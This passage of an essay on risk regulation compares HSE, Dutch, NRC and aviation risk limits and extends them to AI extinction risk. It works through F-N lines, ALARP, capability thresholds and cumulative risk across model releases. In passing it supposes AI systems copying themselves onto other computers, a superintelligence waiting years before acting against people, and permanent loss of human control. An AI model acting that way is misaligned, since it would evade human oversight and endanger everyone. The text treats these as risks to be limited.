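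The meaning of these terms is still in dispute. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended dropping the gross disproportion test in favour of what is "proportionate". The law firm Burges Salmon connects this to a court's earlier remark that the test was an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) kept the three bands but argued that the nuclear industry had become too cautious in applying them. Its example was a target for the public's radiation dose that is less than a hundredth of the average person's yearly dose in Britain from all sources. Ministers promised that an expert panel would define the bands for nuclear sites by June 2026, and that there would be a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" by the end of the year. *Government 'slow walking' on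 delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the clarification of the risk definitions was more than 90 days late at the end of September.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

Under HSE's one numerical limit for societal risk, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial site is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

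The limit comes from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where refineries and gas and chemical stores stood close to people's homes. HSE studied the danger, the operators made improvements, and after Parliament had discussed the reports ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. An advisory committee later endorsed the same limit for transporting dangerous goods. So ministers accepted this level of risk for one existing site, where the alternative was to close businesses or move people. HSE is stricter when refusing permission does little harm. It advises councils against significant new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would be above 10 in a million, a tenth of the upper limit for the public.

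A limit at 50 deaths gives no guidance about accidents that kill 5 people or 5,000. Regulators extend it to accidents of other sizes by drawing an *F-N line* on a graph. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number by ten. An analyst plots a site's estimated accidents as a curve and checks whether any part of it rises above the line.

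The slope of the line sets how much rarer larger accidents must be. If it is −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The line then treats an accident that kills 100 people every 10,000 years the same as one that kills 1,000 every 100,000 years, because both average one death a century. If the slope is −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer, so the line allows fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones. Specialists call this *scale aversion*.

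In its withdrawn guidance, HSE assumed a slope of −1 through the Canvey point, which gives F = 0.01/N. The Dutch government long used a steeper line, F = 0.001/N², as a guide value for hazardous sites, applying it to accidents with ten or more deaths.

| Deaths (N or more) | British point extended at slope −1 | Dutch line, slope −2 | Dutch line is stricter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 100 times |
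| 100 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion a year | 10,000 times |

Dutch aversion to large accidents does not explain the whole difference between the British and Dutch limits. The slope explains why the gap widens down the table, but the Dutch line is already a hundred times stricter at ten deaths. The limits also had different uses. The British point marks the most risk ministers would tolerate at an existing site, while the Dutch line was a guide for planning decisions that local authorities could exceed if they gave their reasons.

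The argument for a steep slope is that one disaster with a thousand deaths does more harm than a thousand accidents that each kill one person. It can destroy a town, overwhelm hospitals and make people lose faith in an industry or a government. But a steep line can also favour the option that kills more people on average, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks each death counts equally. For example, the Dutch line permits a plant with an accident that would kill 10 people once in 125,000 years and rejects a plant with an accident that would kill 100 people once in 5 million years, though the first causes four times as many deaths on average.

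Regulators have not settled on how much extra weight to give accidents that kill many people either. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths would count as about 4,000. Britain's HSE noted that recent research had questioned explicit scale aversion, and told its inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead. At the time, it also did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk, so inspectors could only ask operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

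### The American safety goals

For their first two decades, American reactor regulators had no numerical standard for acceptable risk. They required "reasonable assurance" that a plant posed no undue risk, and relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection. No method for estimating a reactor's overall risk existed until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, two official inquiries recommended that the NRC explain how safe it wanted reactors to be.

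The proposals that followed differed widely. The advisory committee compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, somewhat more than a large plant generates in a year. It suggested that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, wanted to limit the risk to the most exposed individual to 1 in 100,000 a year. Chauncey Starr, of the Electric Power Research Institute, proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million, and argued that owners who wanted to protect their investment would often demand more safety than the public did.

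The NRC adopted its final policy in 1986. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives define how to check this:

- Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby resident's risk of a prompt accidental death. "Nearby" means within a mile of the site boundary.
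- The plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people within ten miles.

Americans had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer, so the objectives, at 0.1% of those risks, come to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. These limits are close to HSE's boundary for negligible risk and far below its upper limit for the public. The Commission did not derive the 0.1% from a calculation, and many in the industry argued for 1%. The Commission reasoned that people living near a plant would have no special cause for concern at 0.1%, and added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

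The advisory committee noticed that the cancer objective is another limit on individual risk, rather than on societal risk as it sounds, because it does not depend on how many people live nearby. A plant that only just met it would cause an average of one cancer death every fifty years if 10,000 people lived within ten miles, and two a year if a million did.

Engineers cannot easily check a plant against a fraction of the cancer rate, so the NRC also uses figures for the plant itself. These are core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years. Both figures are older than the 0.1% objectives, though people often describe them as derived from those objectives. In 1973, regulatory staff suggested one in a million for serious accidents. The advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 for a core melt in 1980, and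 the trade group supported the same number, arguing that accidents like Three Mile Island should happen no more than once in several decades across the whole industry.

In the early 1990s, NRC staff tried to define the size of release that the one-in-a-million figure should cover. They found that any definition would make the figure several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and they gave up. The advisory committee thought it enough to require a core damage frequency of at most 1 in 10,000 a year and a chance of at most 1 in 10 that the containment building would then fail. Together, these limits allow a release once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the abandoned guideline.

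NRC staff stress that the policy is not a regulation. The Commission decided in 1990 that estimates of reactor risk were too uncertain to use the objectives as licensing requirements, and that the goals should be used to judge whether the rules as a whole were strict enough. A sample of plants did better than the objectives required. But the 1983 version of the policy left out the risks of sabotage and theft of nuclear material because the Commission saw no basis for measuring them.

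### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known limit applies to aircraft system failures. The Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance, cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, limits the probability of any failure condition that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to one in a billion per flight hour.

The European regulator's guidance on the equivalent rule for large aeroplanes (AMC 25.1309) includes the derivation, which takes four steps:

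1. Past accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. About a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which makes one per ten million hours.
3. New designs should do no worse than that.
4. Nobody can check a total for the whole aircraft until engineers have analysed every system, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. One in ten million divided by a hundred is one in a billion.

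Aviation guidance limits each catastrophic failure condition to a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators reached this limit by taking the rate of serious accidents from system failures that aircraft of the time already achieved and dividing it among a hundred such conditions, a number the guidance calls arbitrary. If an aircraft had 300 conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems would cause a serious accident about three times as often as the regulators intended. Even at the intended rate, a world fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have about five serious accidents a year from system failures alone. Nobody can fly a design for a billion hours before approving it, so engineers calculate whether it meets the limit from the measured failure rates of individual parts. European rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic,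 however unlikely that failure is.

The calculation protects people only from failures that engineers classify correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down when one faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within seconds, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. False activations contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

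### Reading tolerance from behaviour

Regulators derived most of these numbers from existing risks. HSE looked at the risks to miners and at Canvey Island, the NRC at ordinary accident and cancer rates, and aviation regulators at aviation's accident record. "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", which Starr published in *Science* in 1969, is the classic argument that this is a sound way to set limits.

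Starr assumed that society arrives by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of an activity. If so, a researcher can find out what is acceptable by measuring what people already do. Starr calculated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, smoking, driving and flying, and set them against a measure of benefit, either the money that participants spent on the activity or what it added to their income. Three patterns emerged:

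- People seemed to accept risks about a thousand times greater when they chose them, as skiers do, than when others imposed them, as with electricity supply.
- The acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be about eight times as dangerous.
- The death rate from disease appeared to act as a yardstick for how dangerous other things could be.

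The method has the advantage of relying on what people do, which often differs from what they tell an interviewer. But its results depend heavily on how the researcher measures benefit. Harry Otway and Jerald Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and got quite different relationships between risk and benefit.

In a 1978 article, "How Safe Is Safe Enough?", Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues challenged the assumption that people accept the risks they live with. People may put up with a risk because they do not know about it, cannot afford a safer option or have no say. Basing a limit on their behaviour would then treat their circumstances as consent. To test the assumption, the researchers asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants judged the benefits of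 each item. The others judged its risks and said how much safer or riskier it would have to be to reach an acceptable level.

Participants rated the current risk of most of the activities as too high. The researchers found almost no link between an activity's benefits and the risk that participants thought they faced from it. The link that Starr described appeared only with the risks that participants said would be acceptable. So people may want riskier activities to bring greater benefits, as Starr thought, but live in a society where they don't. Participants also wanted stricter standards for risks that were involuntary, unfamiliar, or potentially catastrophic.

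The sample was small and unusually active in public life. Respondents could also say that everything should be safer without giving anything up, whereas a person who buys a safer car pays for it. Such a survey is therefore a poor basis for setting a precise limit. It still counts against Starr's assumption, because the finding that people object to risks they live with doesn't depend on exact figures. HSE accepts this point when it calls a risk "tolerable", meaning that people endure it for a benefit and still expect someone to reduce it.

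### Benefits, records and survivors

All these regimes judge activities whose benefits people already know. The benefits HSE lists are employment, cheaper production, convenience, and supplies of power, food and water. Because nuclear and coal plants provide the same benefit, electricity, the advisory committee could ask which killed fewer people.

Regulators in these fields also have records of varying quality. Aviation has millions of flights to count. Nuclear regulators have good data on pumps and valves but very few severe accidents to study, and the NRC acknowledged in its 1986 policy that this lack of experience caused much of the uncertainty in its estimates. The advisory committee thought risk estimates would always be incomplete, so the rules needed extra margin to compensate. HSE also warns about accident records, because a technology may have changed since the accidents happened.

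Finally, after an accident in these industries, people remain to correct the mistake. The Three Mile Island accident prompted the NRC to write its safety goals. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and Boeing redesigned the system before the plane flew passengers again. HSE's definition of a tolerable risk includes periodic reviews to see whether new knowledge or techniques would allow further reductions.

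HSE considers the 50-death criterion directly applicable only to major industrial installations, and doubts that it would be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also objects to relying on cost-benefit reasoning alone, arguing that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood", to justify exposing people to the hazard.

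## Extending those limits to the death of everyone

Stuart Russell derives a limit for AI from the acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown. In a late 2025 interview by Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell said that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a meltdown, then the acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

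Other accounts of the argument give different numbers. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports that at a conference in Munich in January 2026, Russell started from a meltdown risk of one in a million a year, arrived at one in 100 million for extinction, and likened that to the risk from an asteroid. The same month, Russell told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be "zero". Taken literally, a limit of zero would make the ban permanent, which is more than Russell asked for in signing the October 2025 statement.

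Russell (2023) gave no figure in his written evidence to the US Senate, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*. He called "safe" too ill-defined a requirement for now, and said developers should at least prove that their systems will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying themselves onto other computers. In February 2026, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, again without naming one. The one-in-a-billion figure comes from remarks in conversation, so it is probably fairer to treat it as an illustration than as a proposal.

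### From a meltdown to extinction

One in ten million is much stricter than the American limits for reactors. The NRC's guideline for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, and *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, cites the same figure as the requirement for reactor designs. The guideline for a large release of radioactive material is one in a million. Engineers calculate lower risks than that for some of the newest designs, so Russell may have been thinking of what good reactors achieve. If he had started from the core damage guideline and tightened it by the same factor of 10 to 100, the acceptable chance of extinction would have been between 1 in 100,000 and one in a million a year.

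That factor of 10 to 100 is harder to defend than the starting point, because a regulator who cared only about average deaths would find the resulting limit lax. The worst meltdown so far, at Chernobyl in 1986, may eventually kill about 4,000 people, according to a United Nations-backed estimate from 2005. Extinction would kill two million times as many. A reactor with a one in ten million chance a year of a meltdown that deadly, which is Russell's meltdown limit, would cause 0.0004 deaths a year on average. Extinction with a chance of one in a billion a year, the strict end of Russell's range, would cause eight. That is about 45 times the average deaths from all of the world's 440 or so reactors together, even if every one ran at Russell's meltdown limit.

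Russell's multiples also depend on the actual risk and the period it covers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts 10% toward the low end of the figures that alarmed the public in September 2026. Only some estimates specify a period. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

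| Period over which the 10% is spread | Chance per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | 10 million | 100 million |
| Ten years | About 1% | 1 million | 10 million |
| A century | About 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 million |

The multiples in Whitworth's interview match a 10% risk spread over a century, though Russell does not mention a period there. In Koch's account Russell says that the industry is off by a factor of ten million, which is right only if the whole 10% falls within one year. (Whether a yearly limit suits a risk that people run once is a separate problem.)

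The choice among these limits matters little for a decision today. A 10% risk would meet even the loosest, 1 in 100,000 a year, only if it were spread over at least 10,000 years. The choice would matter a great deal later, if researchers had cut the risk to one in a million a year and a government had to decide whether that was enough. That risk just meets the limit based on the core damage guideline, but it is 100 to 1,000 times higher than Russell's limit allows.

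### The lines run out to eight billion deaths

Regulators have a more systematic way than Russell's to decide how much rarer a deadlier accident must be. They also set limits on each person's risk that ignore the number of deaths, and for extinction the two kinds of limit give very different answers. If an event would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. HSE's upper limit on the risk to a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, so it would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, or 800,000 deaths a year on average. HSE intended the limit for people who live near a hazard, on the assumption that most of the country does not.

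F-N lines give far lower figures. For 8 billion deaths, extending the British point at a slope of −1 (F = 0.01/N) gives a limit of 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year, or once in 800 billion years, which is more than 50 times the age of the universe. The Dutch line, F = 0.001/N², gives about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, or once in 64 billion trillion years.

The physicist Adrian Kent did a similar exercise during the debate over whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he asked what annual chance of killing everyone would be consistent with established policy on radiation hazards. His answer was about 10⁻¹⁵, on assumptions he considered highly tolerant of risk and with no value placed on future generations.

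| Source of the limit | Highest yearly chance of extinction | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit on risk to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risk | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| The NRC's objective for prompt deaths near a plant | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 80 to 8 |
| British point extended at slope −1 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
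| Kent, from radiation policy | 1 in a million billion | 0.000008 |
| Dutch line, slope −2 | 1 in 64 billion trillion | One death in 8 trillion years |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about six billion billion, and both come from rules that governments wrote for ordinary industrial hazards.

Part of the difficulty is how far the limits have to stretch. Eight billion deaths is 160 million times the 50 deaths at which ministers set the British point, and nobody who chose a slope for an F-N line was thinking about accidents of that size. Over that range, steepening the slope from −1 to −1.1 makes the limit almost seven times stricter. Other engineering scales stop at much smaller accidents. *Affirmative safety* describes an international standard for electronic safety equipment whose worst class of consequence, "catastrophic", means multiple deaths, so the death of a whole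 crew and the death of everyone would fall in the same class.

Asteroids are a useful check on these results. Impacts as large as the one that ended the dinosaurs seem to happen about once in 100 million years, which fits Russell's comparison. If every such impact would kill everyone, the natural risk from these impacts alone already exceeds the extended British limit by a factor of 8,000 and the Dutch one by a factor of 640 trillion.

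These limits can be reasonable even though natural risks exceed them, because they apply only to risk that people choose to add. HSE's boundary for a negligible individual risk is about a ten-thousandth of a person's total chance of dying in a year. A ten-thousandth of the asteroid risk is 10⁻¹² a year, very close to the extended British limit. The match is a coincidence, but someone could defend a limit that small as the point at which a new technology adds nothing noticeable to natural risk. The same argument can't justify the Dutch figure, which would forbid adding one part in a trillion to the asteroid risk, a change too small to matter to anyone's decision.

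The defence of the British figure also depends on treating asteroids as the only background risk of extinction. People already face man-made extinction risks, such as nuclear war. If those came to 1 in 100,000 a year, a ten-thousandth of the total would be one in a billion, at the strict end of Russell's range. A more dangerous world would therefore justify a looser limit on new risks. This result is uncomfortable, though regulators accept something like it whenever they define a negligible risk as a share of the risks people already run.

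A more serious problem with the British figure is that it allows very few deaths. Ministers thought an average of one death a century tolerable for a single industrial area on the Thames. Superintelligence would affect everyone, and might benefit everyone, and people accept far more deaths from other things that most of them use. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year. A government that accepted the same average number of deaths from superintelligence would accept a yearly chance of extinction of about 1 in 7,000.

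Few people would find that acceptable either, because road deaths leave survivors who can build safer roads and cars. A limit based on average deaths could therefore be near one in a trillion or near 1 in 7,000, depending on which activity a government picks for comparison, and the calculation gives no basis for choosing between them.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

The death toll from extinction on an F-N graph includes only people now alive. On the extended British line, the limit for an event that kills everybody is therefore only 1% lower than the limit for one that kills 99% of humanity and leaves 80 million survivors.

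In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between the death of 99% of people and the death of everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the death of 99%, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. If Parfit is right, an F-N line leaves out most of what is bad about extinction. Someone who counts only the interests of people who already exist can accept the line, since on that view the last 1% of deaths are no worse than any others.

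Future people can easily be added to the count, but it is hard to justify any particular number of them. Suppose the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, each living for a century, for a total of 10¹⁶ lives. If an F-N line counted them all as deaths, the British formula would give a limit of 10⁻¹⁸ a year and the Dutch one a limit of 10⁻³⁵. Kent thought there was a respectable case for a bound many orders of magnitude below 10⁻¹⁵ once future lives and risk aversion are taken into account. But the size of the future population and the weight of a life that never begins are both guesses, so nobody could say which of these limits a plan had to meet.

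An F-N graph leaves out catastrophes that cause no deaths, such as a peaceful but permanent loss of human control or a dictatorship that lasts forever without killing anyone. A government that relied on an F-N line would need a separate limit for each of these.

### Reducing the risk as far as is practicable

ALARP compares the cost of each safety measure with the risk it removes, so it avoids the extrapolation. Suppose a measure would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Across 8 billion people, it would save 8,000 lives on average. At $10 million a life, a round figure in the range that American agencies use, the measure is worth $80 billion. If an inspector applied the factor of ten that HSE's rules of thumb suggest for high risks to the public, a developer could refuse the measure only if it cost more than $800 billion.

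In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) used the same arithmetic to explain why a mathematician might work on AI safety. Lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives are worth over $80 trillion, about two-thirds of what the world produces in a year. Eliminating a 10% risk would be worth $8,000 trillion.

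The method no longer makes sense at that scale. Economists derive the value of a life from small risks, for example from the extra wages that workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs. If a worker wants $10 to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death, that doesn't mean the worker would accept certain death for $10 million. The $80 billion figure is still meaningful, because it amounts to $10 from every person on Earth to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. People in poor countries would pay much less, so a worldwide average would be lower. The $8,000 trillion figure is about seventy years of the world's output, and nobody could pay it. Regulators can use ALARP to show that many precautions against extinction would be worth their cost, but they cannot use it to put a price on removing the whole risk.

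The sums stay finite only because they leave out future generations. With 10¹⁶ future lives in the calculation, a one-in-a-million reduction is worth $100,000 trillion. If the loss has no upper bound, no cost is ever grossly disproportionate to any reduction, and a developer must adopt every precaution that helps at all. One more precaution, such as another year of testing, is nearly always possible, so ALARP would in effect ban development permanently.

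Even if extinction is treated as an unbounded loss, there is a point at which further AI precautions do more harm than good, because money and time have other uses that also affect the risk of extinction. Suppose $80 billion would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million if a government spent it on AI precautions, and by two in a million if it spent the money on preventing pandemics. Preventing pandemics is then the better choice however bad extinction is, because the same loss is at stake in both cases. Delay has a similar limit, since the world remains exposed to other dangers while it waits. An unbounded loss prevents a government from accepting more extinction risk in exchange for money or convenience, but not from accepting more of one extinction risk to reduce another.

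The reply is much weaker for a company. A developer that skips an $80 billion precaution is unlikely to spend the money on pandemic prevention, so its choice is between safety and profit. Finding the stopping point also requires estimates of all the other risks, which are hardly more reliable than estimates of the risk from AI. A developer could fully meet the ALARP test even if every affordable precaution still left a 5% chance of extinction. A government would therefore need an upper limit too, as in HSE's scheme, and would still have to find a number for it.

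### Limits for AI developers

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two ways for a developer to decide that a system is too dangerous. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much, for example that a system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold states what a system must not be able to do without certain safeguards. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that can give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon without filters on dangerous questions and strong protection against theft.

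Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung thought that risk thresholds were better founded than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators had the most legitimate claim to make the final choice of risk thresholds.

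In December 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate. The 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks leave the total risk implicit, which suggests that little had changed. The recommendations that Raman and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2025 are more specific than most company frameworks. They set thresholds in eight categories, which include cyberattacks, deception and models that act autonomously, but not human extinction. Because data were scarce, they advised developers to adopt good enough thresholds quickly rather than wait for exact ones.

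A capability threshold is sensible for a chatbot because testers can check what a model can do far more easily than they can estimate the chance that someone will misuse it. But the threshold does not limit how much risk may remain after safeguards are applied. Two companies could adopt the same threshold for biological weapons and both follow their frameworks, even if one had excellent filters and the other had poor ones.

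The problem is worse for superintelligence. A system that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks exceeds every capability threshold anyone has written, even if it is built safely. A government can therefore use capability thresholds to identify when a system falls under a ban, but not to decide when to lift the ban. That decision depends entirely on the safeguards and on how much risk remains once they are working.

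One proposal, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), does call for a limit on the remaining risk. It describes a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas), with a board that sets acceptable levels of risk. The developers would then have to produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is below the board's limit. The board might set a stricter limit for irreversible loss of control than for concentration of power. That ordering is sensible if people can eventually undo a concentration of power, but much less so if the ruler commands an AI that nobody can resist. The proposal does not suggest numbers for these limits.

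*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has never agreed on a tolerable level of risk from AI, developers can borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering for thresholds that nobody can verify, which creates "a veneer of safety". The paper proposes returning to Starr's question of how safe is safe enough and setting public goals. It seems right that the public should choose. But a public goal of one in a billion a year would be as hard to verify as anything a company has written, so a regulator that claimed a system had met it would also create only an appearance of safety.

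*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* similarly concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, because the science of what AI systems can do had too many gaps. As long as that remains true, a board with any of these limits, whether 1% or one in a trillion, would have to keep the ban in place.

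## Yearly rates, per-flight rates and a risk taken once

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure is looser than the American guideline of one in a million per year for a large release from a reactor, although its number is a thousand times smaller. A year has 8,760 hours, so an aircraft that flew continuously could run almost nine times the yearly risk that the guideline allows a reactor, and that is for a single kind of failure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) restates the aviation limit as one catastrophic failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

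The unit should also match the source of the danger. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that failures in flight controls are most dangerous at take-off and landing, so a limit per flight may make more sense than one per hour. Under an hourly limit, a twelve-hour flight is allowed twelve times the risk of a one-hour flight, though each takes off and lands once. An hourly limit fits superintelligence even less well, because software can run as many copies at once. A million copies that each just met a limit of one in a billion per hour would together cause almost nine catastrophes a year on average. But the copies would tend to fail together or not at all, so the number of hours they run is a poor measure of the danger.

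### Why a rate needs a series

Airlines fly so much that regulators expect some of these failures to happen. Large commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). If they flew 100 million hours a year, a failure that just met the limit would happen about once every ten years, and an aircraft has many such possible failures. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure over thirty years at about 10%, which they thought was a reasonable requirement.

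It is reasonable partly because the industry learns from accidents. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate was 60% lower in the last decade than in the one before, while the number of flights rose by 22%. According to Airbus' *Fatal Accidents*, the newest generation of aircraft had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights in 2025, about a third of the previous generation's rate. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights across the industry from 2021 to 2025.

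An estimate that the first superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction is a judgment about a single event, so nobody can check it by counting outcomes over many years or flights.

A fixed time window is also a problem because it leaves out later harms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that developers might count harms that occur within twelve months, to match the business year, but concedes that this would miss biological weapons that take several years to develop. It would also miss a superintelligence that waited two years before acting against people. A limit on transition risk should therefore cover all harm that follows from the decision to permit superintelligence, however late. Among the measures that Littlewood and Strigini list for critical computers, the closest is the probability of completing a mission without failure, though the transition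 to superintelligence has no planned end.

### Three ways to convert

A government can turn a yearly limit into a limit for a one-time risk by multiplying it by a number of years. The looser end of Russell's range, one in 100 million a year, becomes one in two million (5 × 10⁻⁷) over fifty years. This has some logic, because a yearly limit always permits some total. Someone who lives for forty years beside a plant at HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year runs a total risk of about 0.4%. But HSE can close the plant partway through if it looks more dangerous than expected, whereas a government that takes fifty years' risk in one step cannot reverse its decision. The conversion also assumes that superintelligence adds no more risk for the rest of the fifty years, since the transition has used the whole allowance.

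The yearly limit does not imply a period of fifty years. A limit of one in 100 million a year allows a total risk of one in 10 million over ten years and one in 100,000 over a thousand years. Over a billion years, that yearly risk makes extinction almost certain, so a long enough period would justify any transition, however risky.

Natural threats provide a rough check on the fifty-year figure. *The case for reducing existential risks*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that one in 10 million is too low an estimate of the chance of extinction in the next fifty years, even from natural threats alone. The largest asteroid impacts happen once in 100 million years, so the chance of such an impact within fifty years is one in two million, the same as the converted limit.

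The risk of the transition can also be compared with the background risk that superintelligence would remove. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would end them. Over fifty years those dangers add up to about 4.9%, so a transition risk below that would leave humanity more likely to survive the period. This comparison assumes that superintelligence would remove the danger completely, that nothing else would reduce it, and that the only alternative to lifting the ban today is keeping it for fifty years. The third assumption is the least plausible, because a government can wait one more year and accept only 0.1% of additional background risk. If another year of safety work would cut the transition risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, a 4.9% risk is too high to accept now.

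A lifetime budget replaces the yearly rate with one total for all the extinction risk that people may ever take with superintelligence. *risk contracts a crackpot idea to save the world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes such a budget in the form of tradable permits, like those for carbon emissions. In its example, every person alive in 2016 gets a risk allowance of 10⁻¹⁵, which adds up to about 1 in 135,000. When asked where the number came from, the author replied that people would choose the budget arbitrarily.

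| Method | Assumption | Transition risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit × years | One in 100 million a year, for 10 years | 1 in 10 million |
| Yearly limit × years | The same, for 50 years | 1 in 2 million |
| Yearly limit × years | The same, for 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| Background risk removed | 1 in 100,000 a year, for 50 years | 1 in 2,000 |
| Background risk removed | 0.1% a year, for 50 years | 4.9% |
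| Lifetime budget | 10⁻¹⁵ for each person alive in 2016 | About 1 in 135,000 |

A critic of the LessWrong proposal argued that a risk budget should refill. On this view, someone who survives a round of Russian roulette still has a whole future ahead, so the risk already taken should not count against the next decision. The critic also objected to adding up risks, because seven rounds at one in six add up to more than 100%, while the actual chance of dying is 72%. The author correctly answered that the error is negligible for small probabilities. A hundred risks of one in a million come to about 0.01% whether they are added or compounded.

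The argument about refilling is harder to answer. Having taken one risk is no reason to refuse another, but each new risk needs a benefit of its own. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. If the first superintelligence supplies most of those answers, the second can supply only the rest, and someone who would have accepted 2% for all of them has no reason to accept another 2% for the remainder.

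### Two percent, many times

Developers release new models every few months, so the total risk is much larger than the risk per system. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines OpenAI accepting a 2% chance that GPT-5 destroys the world. The same reasoning would justify accepting that risk for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Häggström warns that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

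If each release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 34 releases is 0.98³⁴, or 50.3%, and one more release lowers it to 49.3%. At one release a month, 35 releases take less than three years.

| Risk per release | Chance of catastrophe within 100 releases | Releases until catastrophe is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
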